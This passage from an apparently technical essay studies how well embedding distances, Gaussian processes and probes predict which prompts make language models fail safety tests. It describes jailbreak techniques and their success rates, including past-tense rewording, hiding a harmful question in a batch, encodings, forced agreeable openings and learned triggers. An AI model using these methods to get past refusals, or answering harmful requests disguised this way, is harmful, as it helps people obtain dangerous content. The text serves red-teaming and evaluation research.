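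### When every neighbour is far away

The weighted average gives an estimate even when no tested prompt is near y. Suppose the same three prompts were at Euclidean distances of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 (cosines of about 0.40, 0.28 and −0.13 for vectors of length one). Each weight would shrink to less than a millionth, but dividing by their sum cancels the shrinkage, so the estimate would be 0.79, which is higher than before and looks just as precise. A tester can detect the problem from the sum of the weights, which falls from 1.53 to about 0.0000003, and should make no prediction when that sum is below a set minimum.

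A Gaussian process builds this warning into the estimate. It treats the failure rates of all prompts, tested or not, as normally distributed variables whose correlation falls with distance. In the simplest version, every prompt starts with the same expected failure rate m and the same uncertainty. After tests on a set of prompts X, the expected rate for y and its variance are

μ(y) = m + k(y, X) K⁻¹ (p̂ − m)

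σ²(y) = k(y, y) − k(y, X) K⁻¹ k(X, y)

Here p̂ lists the measured rates, k(y, X) lists the covariances between y and the tested prompts, and K holds the covariances among the tested prompts plus a term for measurement noise.

With a single tested prompt, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose the tester starts with an expected failure rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tested prompt failed 80% of the time. With the same kernel as before, a prompt at distance 0.1 has an expected failure rate of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.16. A prompt at distance 1.1 has an expected rate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the same as the tester's starting values.

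The variance depends on where the tested prompts lie, but not on their results, since p̂ does not appear in its formula. If an encoder placed the two phrasings of the xenophobia question close together, then after a test of one, the Gaussian process would give the other a small error bar, however different their true failure rates. Fitting the kernel's width and the noise level to past results helps, because disagreement among neighbours leads to a smaller fitted width or a higher noise level. But a standard kernel uses the same width everywhere, so a width that suits requests for malware code would be too large for the less predictable requests for ransomware notes.

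### Gaussian processes as a search tool

An early use of Gaussian processes on chatbots was to find failures with few queries. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted a Gaussian process to the sentence embeddings of prompts they had already tried, then used it to choose which prompts to try next from a large pool. They favoured prompts with a high expected improvement, the average amount by which a prompt's offensiveness score should exceed a reference value from earlier tests. They also penalised prompts that resembled earlier failures.

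On BlenderBot-3B, an old chatbot, between 4.3% and 50.2% of the prompts chosen by the Gaussian process got an offensive reply, depending on the pool, compared with 0.8% to 25.2% of random prompts. Sending the 20,000 prompts that a classifier rated most offensive, without using any results from the chatbot, did better than the Gaussian process in three of the five pools. In one of them, this method succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the Gaussian process. When Lee and colleagues gave the Gaussian process the classifier's rating as an extra input, its success rate in that pool rose to 52.5%.

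These success rates are weak evidence of how well a search predicts failures. A search can have a high success rate by drawing prompts from one region full of failures, even if its estimates are wrong everywhere else. And because it picks prompts that are likely to fail, its success rate can't be used to estimate how often the model fails for ordinary users.

Such a search also needs failures to follow a pattern. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) showed this in *AutoODD* with small image classifiers that named a digit and its colour. They removed one digit, one colour or ten random digit-colour pairs from the training data. Their search method combines a language model with Gaussian processes over text embeddings. It found the resulting failures much faster when they shared a digit or a colour than when they were scattered.

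A more recent system from Google DeepMind, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProEval*, learns the Gaussian process's starting assumptions from earlier evaluations of other models. It counts an untested prompt as part of the failure region if

μ(y) + β · σ(y) ≥ λ

where λ is the failure threshold and β sets how cautious the rule is. Take β = 2 and λ = 0.5 in the example above. The prompt at distance 1.1 falls inside the region, at 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, although its expected rate is low, because nobody has tested anything near it. If the tested prompt had never failed, a prompt at distance 0.1 would score 0.02 + 0.33 = 0.35 and fall outside. This suits safety testing, since a lack of nearby evidence becomes a reason to test a prompt instead of a reason to ignore it.

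Huang, Zeng and colleagues report that the system needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a benchmark's average score to within 1%. This is a form of active testing, in which testers choose prompts to estimate an average from a small sample. Errors on individual prompts can cancel in an average, so the result doesn't show that the predictions for single prompts are equally accurate. The system returns no estimate if fewer than three of the earlier models behave like the one under test.

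### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled prompts which coordinates of a vector matter, so it can ignore those unrelated to refusal, which ordinary distance cannot do.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers on the hidden state at a prompt's last token to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The small neural networks were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for two others, compared with 50% for guessing. But a random split put every type of attack in both the training and test data, so these figures probably overstate how well the classifiers would do on a new type of attack.

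Research on routing also compares classifiers with neighbours. A router predicts which of several models will answer a prompt correctly, then sends the prompt to one of them. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), averaging over nearest neighbours was among the leading methods on every benchmark. Eleven trained routers improved on it by at most 0.006 in concordance, a measure of how well a method ranks the models for each prompt.

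*Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that two prompts agree less on which models do best as the distance between their embeddings grows, so a prompt's neighbours are informative. It also reports that the embeddings vary along far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates, about 2 to 28 instead of 768 for one encoder. Having fewer dimensions reduces the number of tests needed, because halving the typical distance to the nearest tested prompt takes roughly 2^D times as many tests in D dimensions. The increase is 32-fold for D = 5 and about a million-fold for D = 20.

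Routing is only partly analogous to predicting refusals. Whether a model can solve a problem depends largely on the subject and difficulty, which text embeddings capture quite well, but a refusal can depend on a few words that barely change the embedding.

### Predicting hidden failures

The most direct test of these estimators on safety failures is probably Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests based on regulations and policies, to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They sampled five responses to each prompt at temperature 0.2, and then 150 fresh responses in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

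The average failure rate was almost the same in both runs, about 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma, but the longer run revealed many more prompts that could fail.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no early failure | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed in the longer run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

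Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict the hidden failures, shown in the last row, using only the five-response results for other prompts. Their main predictor was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of those before it. Its inputs were each prompt's text embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length, punctuation, keywords and readability. They ranked the prompts with no early failure by predicted risk and looked at the top tenth.

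For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top tenth (40.8%) had a hidden failure, which is 2.54 times the average rate (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, 40 of 561 did (7.1%), which is 1.87 times the average rate (1.34 to 2.36). The table lists this ratio, called lift, for other ways of ranking the prompts.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
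| Share of early failures among 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Average similarity to five nearest early failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Logistic regression, embedding and text features | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Boosted trees, benchmark's own labels only | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Boosted trees, text features only | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Boosted trees, embedding only | 2.44 | 1.73 |
| Boosted trees, embedding and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
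| Boosted trees, all features | 2.50 | 2.06 |

The two neighbour rules did nearly as well as the main predictor. On Gemma, predicting from the share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts found 39 hidden failures, one fewer than the trees. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Broadwater and Broadwater ran no tests to compare the methods. Logistic regression did worse than the neighbour rules even though it used more information.

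For Qwen, the text features alone did as well as the embedding, and combining the two added little. The embedding may therefore have predicted Qwen's failures largely through style and vocabulary, which simple counts also capture. For Gemma, the embedding had some predictive value but the text features had almost none. Yet sending the longest prompts first gave a lift of 1.64 on Gemma, and length is one of the text features. The trees may have missed this simple pattern because they had only 84 prompts with early failures to learn from.

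A low predicted risk was only slight evidence of safety. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures (589 of 790) and 81% of Gemma's (174 of 214) were outside the top tenth of prompts by predicted risk. For Qwen, 13.3% of the prompts outside the top tenth had a hidden failure, compared with 16.0% of all Qwen prompts with no early failure. The ranking does help testers find failures with fewer responses. Testing the top tenth for Qwen takes about 74,000 responses and finds 201 failing prompts, while testing random prompts with the same number of responses would be expected to find 79.

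The researchers repeated the test on another, smaller set of harmful requests, 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, using only Qwen. They took five responses and then 20 more, with and without a system prompt that asked the model to be careful. They scored every response by both their own definition of failure and StrongREJECT's.

| System prompt and definition of failure | Hidden failures | Found in top tenth | Expected from random choice |
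|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt, own definition | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Safety prompt, StrongREJECT's | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| No safety prompt, own definition | 21 | 3 | 2.1 |
| No safety prompt, StrongREJECT's | 16 | 2 | 1.6 |

The first row has a lift of 4.98, but random selection would find at least one of the two failures about 19% of the time. The last two rows are close to chance. These results are compatible with the AIRBench findings but add very little to them.

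**Errors by the judge.** One of the two authors scored 200 AIRBench responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The author considered 17 of the 90 responses that the judge had flagged as failures acceptable, and counted 19 of the 100 that it had labelled safe as failures. These error rates can't be applied directly to the whole experiment, because flagged responses made up a much larger share of the sample than of the full runs. The errors still matter, because one wrongly flagged response in 150 is enough to create a hidden failure. The same judge labelled both runs, so a good ranking might partly reflect which prompts confuse the judge.

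### Keeping related prompts out of the test

Testers usually check a predictor by cross-validation. They divide the prompts into groups called folds, train the predictor on all but one, predict the results in the remaining fold, and repeat until they have held out each fold once. If they assign prompts to folds at random, related prompts end up in both the training folds and the held-out fold.

AIRBench's 5,694 prompts cover 314 intents, or about 18 prompts each. With five random folds, a held-out prompt would have about 14 prompts with the same intent in the training data, and these might fill most of its 20 nearest neighbours. The test would then mostly measure whether prompts with the same intent fail alike. Broadwater and Broadwater wanted to know whether results hold for new intents, so they kept all prompts with the same intent in one fold. Both neighbour rules followed this restriction.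 A random split would be right for a tester who expects users to send mainly new versions of requests already in the test set.

A classifier's measured performance can fall substantially when it is tested on a dataset left out of its training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But accuracy also fell on the datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, so single-label datasets don't explain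 the whole drop.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one routing benchmark, 95.5% of the 100 prompts nearest to a given prompt came from the same source dataset. Without that dataset, a single other dataset supplied 78.4% of the nearest prompts on average, but it was rarely the one whose results were most useful for choosing a model. Routing by neighbours then scored 0.6615 (accuracy minus a penalty for cost), compared with 0.6618 for always using the model that had done best on the training data.

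Replacing the text embeddings with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the neighbour method's score to 0.7007. The new neighbours more often required the same answer format, though Torti and colleagues found that this did not explain the whole gain. They used hidden states from this one open model to predict how well many other models would answer, so an outside tester could try the same approach with a closed model. The approach may work less well for refusals, which depend on how developers trained each model.

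Keeping each intent's prompts together doesn't guard against a change of dataset. The AIRBench rankings show that results carry over between intents within one benchmark, but those results might not carry over to prompts from real users.

### Ranked risk and calibrated probability

Scores can rank prompts usefully, with those that fail more often nearer the top, without being calibrated probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, 10% of responses to prompts with a score of 10% are failures. Dividing every score by 10 would leave the ranking and the lift unchanged, but would turn a correct estimate of 10% into 1%. Broadwater and Broadwater use their scores only to rank prompts and do not claim that the scores are calibrated. A ranking is enough for choosing which prompts to test next, but claiming that a prompt fails less than once in 1,000 responses requires a calibrated probability.

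A calibrated score can still be uninformative about individual prompts. If a model fails in 2% of responses overall, a score of 2% for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which prompts are more likely to fail.

To check calibration, a tester can group held-out prompts by score and compare each group's average score with its measured failure rate. This check is hardest for the low scores that matter most for safety. In a group with a true failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 responses will contain about three failures, which is too few to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% with confidence.

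*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a lower limit on a different quantity, the number of responses until the first unsafe one. This number should reach or exceed the limit for 90% of prompts. For a prompt that fails 2% of the time, the right limit is 6, because the first five responses are all safe about 90% of the time. The method first trains a model to predict the limit from the prompt. It then samples responses to a separate set of prompts, estimates how often the first unsafe response comes before the predicted limit, and adjusts the limits until this happens for about 10% of prompts.

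The method was tested on about 99,000 sentence openings. Llama 3.2 1B completed them, and an automatic toxicity classifier judged the completions. The unadjusted limits were too cautious on these prompts, and in a simulation they also missed the 90% target. The adjusted limits came close to 90% in both cases.

The guarantee holds only on average over new prompts, and it assumes they come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it can fail for prompts selected because their limits are especially high or low. A tester who skips the prompts with the highest limits is selecting prompts in this way. Among 1,000 prompts, the guarantee allows about 100 to fail before their limits, and these could be the 100 that the tester skipped.

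## Features that make distant prompts fail alike and close prompts differ

Neighbour averages and classifiers trained on embeddings both predict poorly when a property of a prompt changes the model's behaviour but barely affects the distance between prompts. Such a property is a non-local feature. Whether a feature is non-local depends on the distance measure, since two prompts that differ in that feature may be close in a text encoder's embeddings but far apart in the tested model's hidden states.

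Prompts on unrelated subjects can fail alike because they share a feature such as language, tense, encoding, length, a fictional frame or a format that packs many questions into one prompt. Suppose a model refuses plain requests about fraud and weapons but answers both when they are written as dialogue in a play, and a tester has found this only for fraud. The tested prompts nearest to the weapons play may all be plain requests about weapons, which the model refused. Averaging those results would wrongly put the play's failure probability near zero.

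Other non-local features make a model behave differently on prompts that look almost identical. The clearest example is a learned trigger, a word or string that training has tied to a change in behaviour, by design or by accident. If adding a trigger moves the embedding by 0.02 and raises the failure probability from 0 to 1, then L must be at least 50, which is too large to rule out any failure probability at ordinary distances. A tester who never includes the trigger sees only refusals and gains false confidence, while one who happens to include it in every prompt gets a false alarm, because the model would refuse the same requests without it.

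Testing more rewordings is a poor defence against triggers. If one random rewording in 100,000 contains the trigger, a set of 1,000 rewordings has only about a 1% chance of including it. The published insider-trading scenario may contain an accidental trigger.

### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and both lead to non-local features.

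Competing objectives can make distant prompts fail alike. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a harmful request may also tell the model to begin its response with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so training favours following it, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text.

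The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, for instance, answered harmful questions written in a common computer encoding. An encoding or an instruction about the opening phrase can accompany a request on any subject, so the resulting failures can occur throughout the embedding space.

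Wei and colleagues supported the first idea with controls. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another type of prompt listed rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the rules, the model gave no harmful answer to any request in the dataset. The original and reversed prompts probably have close embeddings, because they share most of their words and encoders handle negation poorly. They are therefore probably also examples of close prompts with different outcomes.

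Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried, using models that are now long out of date. It is less clear whether the ideas can predict which untested prompts will fail. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims that attacks combining several techniques support mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a combination goes further beyond what safety training covered. But combining techniques could also increase the pressure to comply, so competing objectives could explain the results too.

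To predict failures from mismatched generalisation, a tester has to know what the safety training covered, and developers rarely publish this. Without this information, a tester can easily call a form of prompt "uncovered" after it has succeeded. The past tense is a useful test because few people would have identified it as unusual in advance.

### Tense and language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as a failure if any attempt got a harmful answer. The table shows results for five of the models, as judged by GPT-4.

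| Model | Direct request | Future tense, 20 attempts | Past tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests after a single past-tense attempt, but to only about 2% of the ordinary paraphrases that Addepalli and colleagues made from questions in the same benchmark. Differences in sampling settings, and possibly in how strict the judges were, are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

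Tense can cause both kinds of error. The model fails on past-tense requests about both hacking and fraud, although their subjects differ. Each request also shares most of its content words with its present-tense version, so the two probably have similar embeddings, but the model refuses the present-tense version.

Tense may be only part of the cause, because the rewording also turns commands into questions and asks what people did instead of what to do. The future-tense versions were questions too, and they raised GPT-4o's failure rate from 1% to 61%, so much of the increase may come from the indirect question or from having 20 attempts. Tense mattered much more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose failure rate was 53% with the past tense and 5% with the future tense.

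Some of the answers may also be less harmful than the figures suggest. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 88% to 65%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that o1 models often gave only generic information, such as how to write a certain kind of article instead of the article itself. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response completely answers the original question, which a general account of past events would often not do.

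The past tense also didn't work equally well for every request. If it had a 57% chance of working on each attempt at any request, it would have worked at least once in 20 attempts for practically all of them, but it never worked for 12%. For most models, it worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about these last three subjects contain more words that mark them as harmful. The subject of a request, which embeddings do capture, therefore still helps predict the result.

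A fine-tuning experiment gave some support to mismatched generalisation as an explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. Failures fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training mixture, and to zero when they made up 5%. Refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% with the first mixture and to 22% with the second.

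The o1 models' failures are harder to explain by unfamiliar form. When a past-tense request succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered because the question was about history. It had apparently recognised the possible harm, so unfamiliar form was not the only cause. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* treats "for educational purposes" as a case of competing objectives, and a question about history is similar, so the same past-tense prompt can fit either explanation.

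Mukhopadhyay (2026) reports in *PAST2HARM* that past-tense requests worked better than future-tense ones on three image generators, but the method also adds historical detail over several turns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tense.

Papers differ on whether safety training carries over to other languages. Wei and colleagues list translation among the disguises that can make it fail. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, citing other researchers, write that common training methods tend to generalise to other languages but fail to generalise to other tenses. Both claims could be true if refusals carry over well to widely used languages and badly to rare ones.

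Translating a prompt can move its embedding a long way, while changing its tense probably moves it much less. If refusals do carry over between languages but not between tenses, embedding distance is misleading in both cases, so it is a poor substitute for knowing what safety training covered.

### One harmful question among many

Batch prompting puts several questions into one prompt to save money. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse a harmful question placed among harmless ones. The study used three open and three commercial models, and counted a response as harmful when at least two of three classifiers labelled it harmful. The table shows results on the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

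| Model | Failures alone | Failures in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 55% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 53% |

In 2023, Wei and colleagues listed many unrelated requests in a row as a likely case of mismatched generalisation. The weakness appears in much newer models, which supports the idea more strongly than explaining an attack after it has worked.

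Prompt length alone doesn't explain the result. The batches for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 906 tokens, while another attack that surrounds the request with long text used 6,654 tokens and succeeded only 40% of the time.

The models failed more often when the harmless questions in the batch were school maths problems than when they were related to the harmful question. Llama 3.1 8B failed 55% of the time with maths problems and 31% with related questions. The rates were 65% and 12% for Phi-4, and 52% and 42% for GPT-5.3 Chat. This makes the failures harder to predict from embedding distance. A text encoder would probably place a prompt that is mostly maths near harmless maths prompts that the model answers, so a tester who looked only near known harmful requests would miss it.

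Changing only the order of questions in a batch also had large effects. When Kim, Kim and colleagues moved the harmful question to different places in a batch of seven, without changing the kind of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate ranged from 5% to 48%, and GPT-5.3 Chat's from 33% to 54%. Encoders respond somewhat to order, but nothing suggests that their response matches the change in failure rate.

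Linear classifiers on the hidden states could still detect the harmful question where it appeared, but the signal at the end of the prompt faded as the batch grew. The refusal score fell towards the level of harmless prompts. This fits mismatched generalisation, because the model represents the harm but does not carry that information through an unfamiliar format.

Competing objectives may also contribute. Kim, Kim and colleagues used four open reward models, which score responses and can guide a model's training. As the batch grew, the scoring advantage of refusing only the harmful question over answering everything shrank. For large enough batches, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. This evidence is indirect because the developers of the tested models may have used different reward models.

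Kim, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 batches to separate the two explanations. Training on good responses alone cut the average failure rate from 41% to 24%, while training on pairs of good and bad responses cut it to 0.5%. They conclude that the main problem is a weakened preference for safe responses, more than a lack of exposure to batches. This seems too strong, because training on pairs also gave the model more information about how to respond to batches by showing it what to avoid as well as what to write.

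### Predicting success under an unfamiliar attack

If all jailbreaks worked through the same internal feature, a classifier trained on some jailbreak methods should predict which prompts succeed under another. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* tested this on five open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and had an automatic judge label the responses. They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn.

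The probes read the hidden state at the prompt's last token, averaged over layers. The three types were a linear probe, a small neural network, and a small transformer. Mean accuracy on the attack left out of training was typically under 70%, lower than on attacks seen in training, and often fell below the guessing baseline. Few probes exceeded 80%. All three types did consistently better only on Ministral, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training.

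A probe that scores below the guessing baseline may have learned a rule that is reversed under the new attack. Suppose longer prompts succeed more often in role-play attacks but less often in encoding attacks. A probe that learned this rule from role-play attacks would then predict success for longer encoded prompts, which are less likely to succeed. A random split can hide this problem because the probe can identify attacks from its training data and predict their usual result.

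Chance may also have affected the results for some models. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded about 42 times in 300 (14%), and the median attack succeeded about 6 times (2%). Each of the ten best methods therefore had between 6 and 42 successes, which is very few for testing a probe. Attacks on Ministral succeeded much more often, so the better results for that model may partly reflect having more successes to learn from.

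These results can be reconciled with the experiments of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in which subtracting one jailbreak's vector stopped most otherwise successful jailbreaks of other types. A large push along a shared direction can restore refusals even if the natural differences between prompts along that direction are too small to predict which ones succeed. The probe paper also acknowledges that a universal feature might exist that its probes could not find. Either way, a tester can infer little about accuracy on a new type of attack from accuracy on known types.

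### Rewriting as a movement of the vector

Failures under an attack might follow a pattern even if they are spread across the embedding space. If the attack moved every prompt's vector in the same way, a tester could predict where a rewritten prompt would land. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 rewriting operations and seven models of 0.12 to 32 billion parameters. The operations include rephrasing a prompt as a direct question, asking for an answer in a certain format or language, and applying a simple letter-substitution cipher. The 13 appear to consist of six operations, their inverses and the cipher, so they cover about seven distinct changes.

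For each operation and model, Wang and colleagues took 50 to 200 pairs of vectors, with x for the original prompt and y for the rewritten one. They fitted

y ≈ αx + b

where α is a single number that scales the whole vector and b is a shift that is the same for every prompt. They fitted α and b on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest, repeating this with five random splits. Averaged over the 13 operations, the cross-validated R², the share of the variation in y that the formula accounts for, was between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the model. A shift without scaling reached only 0.54 to 0.71. Giving each coordinate its own scaling improved the fit by about 0.01 or less in six of the seven models.

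The good fit may largely come from how they computed the vectors. The main results use the hidden states after the model's first block of layers, averaged over all tokens. Suppose an operation adds the same m tokens to a prompt of n tokens, and the tokens hardly affect each other's vectors at such an early stage. If the added tokens have the average vector w, the new average is

y = (n·x + m·w) / (n + m)

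This is exactly a scaling by α = n/(n + m) and a shift by b = m·w/(n + m). For example, adding 40 tokens to a 60-token prompt gives α = 0.6 and b = 0.4w. Real prompts differ in length, and a paraphrase or a cipher replaces words instead of adding them, so this can't explain every result. But an operation that mostly adds a fixed instruction would fit the formula well whether or not the model responds to it consistently.

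Wang and colleagues also checked how the fitted operations combine. When two operations were applied in sequence, the product of their scalings came within 6.4% of the scaling fitted to the combined operation. Averaging would also make the scalings multiply, since adding m₁ tokens and then m₂ gives n/(n + m₁) · (n + m₁)/(n + m₁ + m₂) = n/(n + m₁ + m₂). The combined operations fitted less well overall, with an R² of about 0.55.

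An operation and its inverse should produce shifts in opposite directions, so their cosine should be 1 after one shift is flipped. In the averaged first-block vectors, the lowest cosine for any pair and model was 0.887. At the last token of the last block, the lowest cosine for each model ranged from −0.89 to 0.77, so the shifts were no longer reliably opposite. This matters because much of the evidence about refusal comes from hidden states near the end of the prompt. Applying the cipher twice restores the original text, but the operation fitted to it only partly undid itself, scoring about 0.5 on a measure where 1 means full reversal.

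The experiment did not measure behaviour, because the models processed the prompts without generating responses. A high R² also does not show that the formula preserves the information that determines whether a model refuses. Suppose the topic accounts for 90% of the variation between vectors and the refusal score accounts for the other 10%. A formula that predicts the topic perfectly, but predicts the refusal score no better than guessing its average, would have an R² of 0.9.

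### Following a transformation across requests

After finding a failure, a tester can reword the same request and look for failures within a small ball around it in embedding space. Alternatively, the tester can identify what changed the outcome, such as the past tense, and apply the same transformation T to other requests. Its average effect is

Δ_T = average of p(T(x)) − p(x)

over a set of requests x. This doesn't require the formula of Wang and colleagues or any embedding at all, because the tester rewrites the text itself.

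When a transformation produces a new failure, applying it to ten other requests is probably a better first follow-up than testing ten rewordings of the same request. The tense and batch transformations each raised failure rates across many subjects, while ordinary rewordings of a refused request seldom made GPT-4o fail. If a transformation works on half of all requests, applying it to ten will reveal at least one failure 99.9% of the time, assuming that a failure shows up whenever the transformation works. An experiment that gave both strategies the same number of responses would provide better evidence, especially if it counted failures on different subjects.

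This approach is much worse at detecting narrow effects. If a transformation works on only 2% of requests, a test of ten requests will miss it about 82% of the time. Many transformations are probably narrow. For example, the suffixes that Ball, Hasrati and colleagues optimised for Llama 3.2 1B usually failed on other prompts. The tester should also choose requests on a range of subjects, because rewriting requests in the past tense worked much better for some subjects than others.

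A useful test includes a control that changes the prompt in a similar way but lacks the suspected feature. The future tense was the control for the past tense, and reversed rules were the control for the rules that excluded refusals. Without a control, a tester may attribute a failure to tense when any indirect question would have caused it, and then fail to test other indirect questions.

Searching the ball around a prompt is still worthwhile for failures that depend on a particular request or wording. When requests were rewritten in the past tense, GPT-4o failed on 57% of them with one attempt and 88% with 20, so the exact wording or the random sampling mattered even after the transformation was fixed. The best order is to test the transformation across requests first, to find out how widely it works, and then search around the requests where it didn't work. Neither search will find a transformation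 that the tester hasn't thought of, or a trigger that appears in none of the prompts. Wang and colleagues' separate fine-tuning experiment measured refusals, but it examined how far the effects of training spread, so it does not show whether a transformation affects different requests alike.

### Whether a better representation would solve the problem

Whether a feature is local depends on how distance is measured, so a better representation could in principle make a non-local feature local. For example, if an embedding placed all past-tense requests close together and far from their present-tense versions, a tester could predict whether a past-tense request would fail from the results for its neighbours.

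A representation in which nearby prompts have similar failure probabilities always exists, so its existence doesn't show that failures on untested prompts can be predicted. For example, each prompt's vector can be a single number, its failure probability p(x). The distance between two prompts is then |p(x) − p(y)|, and local smoothness holds perfectly with L = 1. But the tester can't place an untested prompt in this representation without already knowing its failure probability, which is the quantity to be predicted.

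A developer can easily fall into a less extreme version of this circularity. After discovering that the past tense causes failures, the developer can add a coordinate for tense or train the encoder on past-tense examples. The new distance will fit the known failures better, but it may not predict failures in batches any better. If the developer then adds a coordinate for batches and reports how well the distance predicts those failures, the result only confirms a feature that someone had already found.

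To predict failures from an untested feature, the tester would have to fix the representation before seeing any results for that feature and be able to compute it without sampling responses. The representation should also predict failures better than length, topic and attack type do. The tester should hold out every example of the feature, because holding out only some of the past-tense prompts, for instance, tests only whether the tester can recognise more past-tense prompts.

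The best evidence for a general representation comes from the refusal direction. Kim, Kim and colleagues computed it from single prompts, and its score still fell as batches grew and failures became more common. A distance based on that score would have placed larger batches closer to harmless prompts, without any training on batches. However, the result is for averages, so it doesn't show how well the score would predict the outcome for an individual batch.

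*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. It attributes the drop to superficial patterns that the probes had learned. These probes predicted whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model would refuse it. But together with the results on attacks left out of training, this drop suggests that an accurate representation of known failures often reflects the particular examples used to build it.

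Hidden states also save less work than they seem to, because a tester must have the prompt and run it through the model to compute them. This is less work than sampling and judging 150 responses, but the tester can't use it to learn about a format that nobody has written yet.

We could still place some trust in a representation if it kept working on one left-out feature after another. But even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of failure as high as 26% on the next feature. This bound assumes that the next feature is drawn at random from the same collection as the first ten, and attackers have good reason to look for features that violate that assumption.

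## How the pattern of failures shifts when the model changes

A test result can predict the model's behaviour on a neighbouring prompt only if the model hasn't changed since the test. Developers often change their models, sometimes because a tester has reported a failure. The tester then needs to know how far the fix extends beyond the prompts the developer trained on, and whether earlier results still hold for the new model.

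### How far a repair spreads

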